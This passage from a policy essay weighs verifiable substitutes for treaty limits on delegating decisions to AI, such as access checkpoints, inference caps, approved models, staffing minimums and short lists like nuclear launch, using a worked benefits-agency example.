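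The clerk who signs everything would still pass, as would the hasty drone operator who had learned to wait. Speed is also weaker evidence of automation than it is in combat, because a drone that waits for a person may lose its target, while a bank loses almost nothing by holding its automatic refusals until the next morning. Some credit decisions also produce no letter. If a model chooses which customers get a loan offer, those it leaves out may never know that there was a decision.

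A budget is harder to divide into events. Suppose a minister approves a budget of 4,000 lines with one signature. A sealed record of the signature would show who approved the total, but not who set each amount. The ministry could require the minister to approve every line separately, but at ten minutes per line this would take about 17 weeks of full-time work, so officials would have to decide most of the lines. Each line would then need its own named official. The amounts also depend on one another, since money added to one program must come from somewhere else. If a model proposed all 4,000 amounts together, an official who judged a single line carefully might have no say over the balance between them.

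Inspecting payments doesn't solve this problem. A $2 million payment to a hospital in June is easy to count, but it only carries out a choice that someone made months earlier. Inspectors could trace the payment to a budget line and the line to an approval, but that would only lead them back to the signature.

Policy drafting has almost none of the features the scheme depends on. The choices that matter may include which problem to address, which options to leave out and how to word an exception. Officials make them over weeks of meetings and drafts, often without noticing that they have decided anything. A ministry could save every version of the text and record who edited it, but that would show only who typed the words. An official could read a model's proposal on a phone on the way to work and type it into the draft from memory, and the ministry's records would name the official as the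 author.

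## Whether delegation limits can be rewritten in terms that can be checked

All these difficulties come from a rule that people must make the decision. A treaty could instead forbid something that delegation depends on and that an inspector can see. Similarly, road laws aim to make people drive carefully, but they limit speed and alcohol because the police can't measure care. If there is a similar substitute for delegation, nobody would need to find out who decides, and much of the argument for pessimism would no longer apply.

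*Verifying International Agreements on AI* supports this objection up to a point. Its methods could in principle verify any rule on large-scale AI that negotiators can express as a measurable property of models, data or code, and the paper shows how to express many aims this way. For example, a duty to reduce risks could become a requirement to filter certain inputs. But the paper warns that a Verifier can confirm compliance with such a rule without learning whether the rule serves its purpose.

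Negotiators could choose from at least five kinds of substitute:

- An *access rule* keeps AI away from the system that pays, orders or fires.
- A *capacity rule* limits how much inference an institution, or the whole world, may run.
- A *model rule* allows only approved or weaker models in a given institution.
- A *staffing rule* requires a minimum number of reviewers or minutes per case.
- A *short list* reserves a few rare and grave acts for named people.

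A good substitute would be easy to check and would track who really decides, while leaving people free to ask AI for advice.

Suppose a benefits agency decides a million claims a year, and a model reads each file and recommends an outcome. An official needs about 15 minutes to judge an ordinary claim properly and works 1,600 hours a year. If officials are to make all the decisions, the agency needs about 156 of them, which is more than it would like to employ.

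### Keeping AI away from the payment system

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out an access rule for weapons. Inspectors can't realistically read all of a drone's software, which is long, secret and partly the product of machine learning. The owner would therefore divide the drone's systems into *quarantine zones*, which stay closed and which inspectors assume contain AI, and *verification zones*, which are open to inspection. The system that releases weapons has to be in a verification zone, while fuel management can stay in quarantine. The inspector then traces where the weapons system gets its instructions. If any could come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection because AI might control the weapons.

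The owner can separate the zones physically, by not connecting them, or with a *checkpoint*, a fairly simple program that lets some instructions through and blocks others. What Mittelsteadt calls a *centaur checkpoint* could let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not the command to fire.

In the benefits agency, the payment system would be in a verification zone and the model in quarantine. The model could put its recommendation on an official's screen, but the checkpoint would accept orders to pay or stop paying only from officials' terminals. Inspectors would need access to the terminals too, because a program there could imitate an official's keystrokes. The checkpoint should also accept only one claim per order, so that an official couldn't approve a list of 4,000 claims with a single click.

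This rule allows almost all useful advice and ensures that a person could have stopped every payment, but that person might not have noticed a reason to. Copying a million of the model's answers at 20 seconds each takes about 5,600 hours, so the agency could replace its 156 officials with four clerks who copy the answers and still pass the inspection.

The same rule restricts a weapon more than it restricts the agency, which would lose only four salaries. Harack and colleagues point out that a state could bar the AI on a drone from firing and have an automated system elsewhere send the order to fire. The drone would then have to stay in contact with that system, which limits its range and exposes it to jamming. So even a state that cheated would lose some of the military benefit of autonomy.

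Inspectors would also need to know that nobody had changed the system after they left. Mittelsteadt suggests keeping a hash of the inspected code to compare with later versions, or fitting a sensor that learns the normal pattern of radiation from the system's electronics and reports any change. In research funded by the US military, a similar sensor detected malware more than 99% of the time. But a benefits agency has to update its payment software whenever the law changes, and each lawful update would alter the hash and require another inspection.

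Mittelsteadt expects many existing systems to need redesigning because their parts are too interconnected to divide into zones, and warns that opening some systems to inspectors could make them easier to hack. Harack and colleagues think states are unlikely to accept such inspections of weapons, because inspectors would probably learn unrelated secrets and would have to repeat the inspection for every weapon of the same type. The access rule is easier to check at a benefits agency, which has less to hide, but it also achieves less there.

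### Rationing inference

A limit on how many chips an institution may own is simpler to verify. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the Verifier needs only a declaration of the chips and a way to search for large undeclared clusters, and doesn't need to know what the chips are doing.

For the same reason, compliance with the limit is almost no evidence of who decides. By the earlier estimate, one chip could process the agency's million claims in about a month. Suppose the agency's 156 officials decide every claim themselves, but each uses 150,000 tokens a day to translate letters and search case law. Over 220 working days they use about 5 billion tokens, as many as the model would need to decide all the claims. A cap tight enough to prevent the delegation would also prevent the translation and research, and it would allow more decisions as models came to need less computation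 for each one.

A worldwide cap would instead work by making inference scarce and therefore expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* assumes that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour. If a cap raised that price a hundredfold, a decision that takes 2.5 seconds of chip time would still cost only 14 cents, while 15 minutes of an official's time costs $10 at $40 an hour. The agency would still save money by delegating. Long before the price rose enough to stop it, people would have given up many less valuable uses of AI. The cap could return to people those decisions that require a team of agents to deliberate at length. A decision that took a thousand times as much inference would cost about $140, compared with $10 for the official.

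### Allowing only approved models

A Verifier can probably learn to confirm which model wrote a declared text. Harack and colleagues also discuss hardware that could prove that only models on an agreed list had ever been loaded into a chip's memory. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to be much easier if a treaty covers only the most capable systems. This helps a treaty on dangerous models, but a less capable system can decide a benefits claim. Checks on declared chips also don't rule out an official using another model on a laptop.

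Weaker models could still return some authority to people, because in Aghion and Tirole's theory a reviewer studies more files when the recommendations are worse. In the earlier bank example, reviewers studied 5% of files. The model had a usable recommendation for 98% of files, worth on average 90% as much to the reviewers as their own choice. If a rule limiting models lowered the share of files with a usable recommendation to 90% and the average value to 80%, the same assumptions imply that reviewers would study about 12% of files. The model would have real authority over 79% of files, down from 93%.

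Claimants would get worse recommendations as a result of this shift. A better model might have noticed a missing payslip, or a benefit that the family didn't know it could claim. The treaty could instead approve models by task. It could allow a model that translates letters and lists missing documents, but not one that recommends an outcome. This rule would correspond more closely to delegation, but it would also forbid officials from asking a model for a second opinion.

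### Requiring enough people and enough time

If a staffing rule required an official to spend 15 minutes on each claim, inspectors could start by checking the payroll. An agency that decides about a million claims a year would need about 156 officials to comply. If it had only 20, they could spend 15 minutes on at most 128,000 claims, so the agency must have broken the rule for at least 87% of its claims. If inspectors found all 156 officials at their desks, they would know only that the agency could have complied.

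The rule may work better than this suggests, because it reduces what an agency gains by cheating. Most of the saving from delegation comes from wages, so an agency that has to pay $10 million a year for 250,000 hours of review anyway has little reason to tell its officials not to read the files. A bored official may still skip one. A military command often delegates mainly for speed, so it could still gain by skipping review even with enough officers on the payroll.

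Canada already has some procedural requirements that inspectors could check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* governs software that federal institutions use to make or support decisions about people and businesses. For systems with the greatest potential impact, it requires recurring training and a way to verify that employees have completed it. Training records could show that an official understood the software, but not that the official had read a particular file.

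A staffing rule leaves people free to use advice, but it wastes time on easy cases. A simple claim that software could pay correctly in seconds would still take an official 15 minutes. If the agency could hire only 100 officials, they would process 640,000 claims a year, and 360,000 families would have to wait.

### Reserving a few grave decisions

The Canadian directive also contains a rule close to a short list. It sorts systems into four levels by likely impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two, where the effects may be lasting or irreversible. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two, where the effects are usually reversible. The directive's other duties don't depend on finding out who decides, because the directive applies even if the software only assists an officer, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope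 of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. This broad scope is easy to check, and it does little harm because many of these duties, such as telling people about the software, don't stop anyone from using it for advice.

Suppose the agency's short list covers ending all of a family's benefits and accusing a claimant of fraud, which come up 2,000 times a year in total. At three hours each, these decisions would keep four officials busy. About eight would come up each working day, so an inspector could pick one from that morning and ask the named official to explain it before anyone could prepare an answer. The same test would be less reliable for ordinary claims, because an official who sees 30 files a day may honestly not remember a particular one.

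People also seem to pay more attention to decisions that are rare and important. Claude Code users, for example, reject plans far more often than routine permission requests. An official who decides two serious cases a day might likewise study each more carefully than an official who approves small payments all day.

The list's weakness is that it leaves out the other 998,000 claims, which the agency could let software decide. The agency could also keep a case off the list by cutting a family's benefits to a dollar a month instead of ending them. The Canadian directive allows a similar problem, because the official responsible for a program also completes the assessment that sets the program's level.

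Nuclear launch is the most promising candidate for an international short list of decisions reserved for humans. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States have all endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. But as of July 2026, these states had not agreed on definitions and were not discussing how to enforce the principle. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also found little clarity about what terms such as "human-in-the-loop" mean to different governments.

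The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. US policy also requires a human in the loop for "informing" the president's decision. This broader rule better reflects what actually controls the decision, because a president who acts on a false warning may have had no way to know it was false. But it would be much harder to check. The US nuclear command and control system has more than 200 components, and some early-warning sensors already use simple AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*.

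Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, proposes adding an access rule that would keep AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, so that it could not set off a launch by itself. Inspectors might be able to use Mittelsteadt's zones to check this without seeing the rest of the system. But a nuclear state may be least willing to show a rival the link that carries the launch order, because the rival might learn how to block it.

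Even if AI were perfectly disconnected from the launch system, it could still influence the decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI center, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on. That information comes partly from conventional sensors and intelligence systems that no one would think of as part of a launch. Kimball would therefore also ban AI software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans.

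Each extension, however, forbids more advice from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes AI as useful for planning and for predicting when equipment needs maintenance. A list limited to launch would allow both uses. Kimball's ban would rule out part of the planning, and a ban on all AI in nuclear operations would rule out the maintenance predictions too.

A narrow launch rule may also forbid something nobody intended to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend on political decisions, however technology or the law changes. If so, a promise to follow the rule is easy to keep and changes little. It could still help protect against accidents, or against a future government that feels it has too little time to decide.

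### Why the easier checks miss more

The table shows what each rule would achieve at the benefits agency.

| Rule | How inspectors would check it | How closely it tracks who decides | Useful advice it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Examine the payment system, checkpoint and terminals | Partly: a person can stop every payment, but four clerks could copy the model's answers | Almost none |
| Capacity | Count declared chips and search for large hidden clusters | Hardly at all: one chip could process every claim in a month | Most of it, if the cap is tight enough to prevent delegation |
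| Models | Confirm which models the declared chips run | Slightly: weaker models may lead officials to study more files | Advice from the best models |
| Staffing | Check the payroll and count officials | Partly: too few officials proves a violation, but enough of them doesn't prove compliance | None, but simple claims take longer |
| Short list | Question named officials about recent decisions | Fairly closely for 2,000 decisions, not at all for the other 998,000 | None |

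The capacity rule fits the expected pattern best. It is the easiest to check because chips are easy to count. But the agency needs chips for advice as well as for decisions, so the rule tracks authority least closely and, if tight, forbids the most advice. A rule aimed more directly at delegation has to cover what officials do with the advice, which is harder for an inspector to see. The model rule has a similar problem unless it bans recommendations altogether.

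The access rule is a partial exception, because a missing connection is visible and changes what the AI can do. Its only weakness is that a person can take the place of the connection. The short list is an exception for the decisions it covers, but it avoids the usual drawback by leaving out nearly all other decisions.

Negotiators could combine the two. For the agency's 2,000 most serious decisions, the checkpoint would accept an order only from a named official's terminal, one case at a time, and inspectors would question some of those officials the same day. The agency would need four people for this work. It could still use any model for advice, and an official might still rely on a misleading summary, but approving a file unread would risk discovery.

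The same combination could work for a few military acts if states accepted the inspections, but the list would have to name events that both sides could recognize, such as a nuclear launch. The Shenzhen promise names no such event. AsiaOne describes it as covering "military decisions that use artificial intelligence technologies", and a rival can't see most military decisions or tell which of them used AI.

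How useful such a treaty would be depends on why its members wanted a limit. Two nuclear powers that fear an accidental war might get most of what they need from a short list. The list would do much less about the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because that loss would come from ordinary decisions like the 998,000 the list leaves to software.
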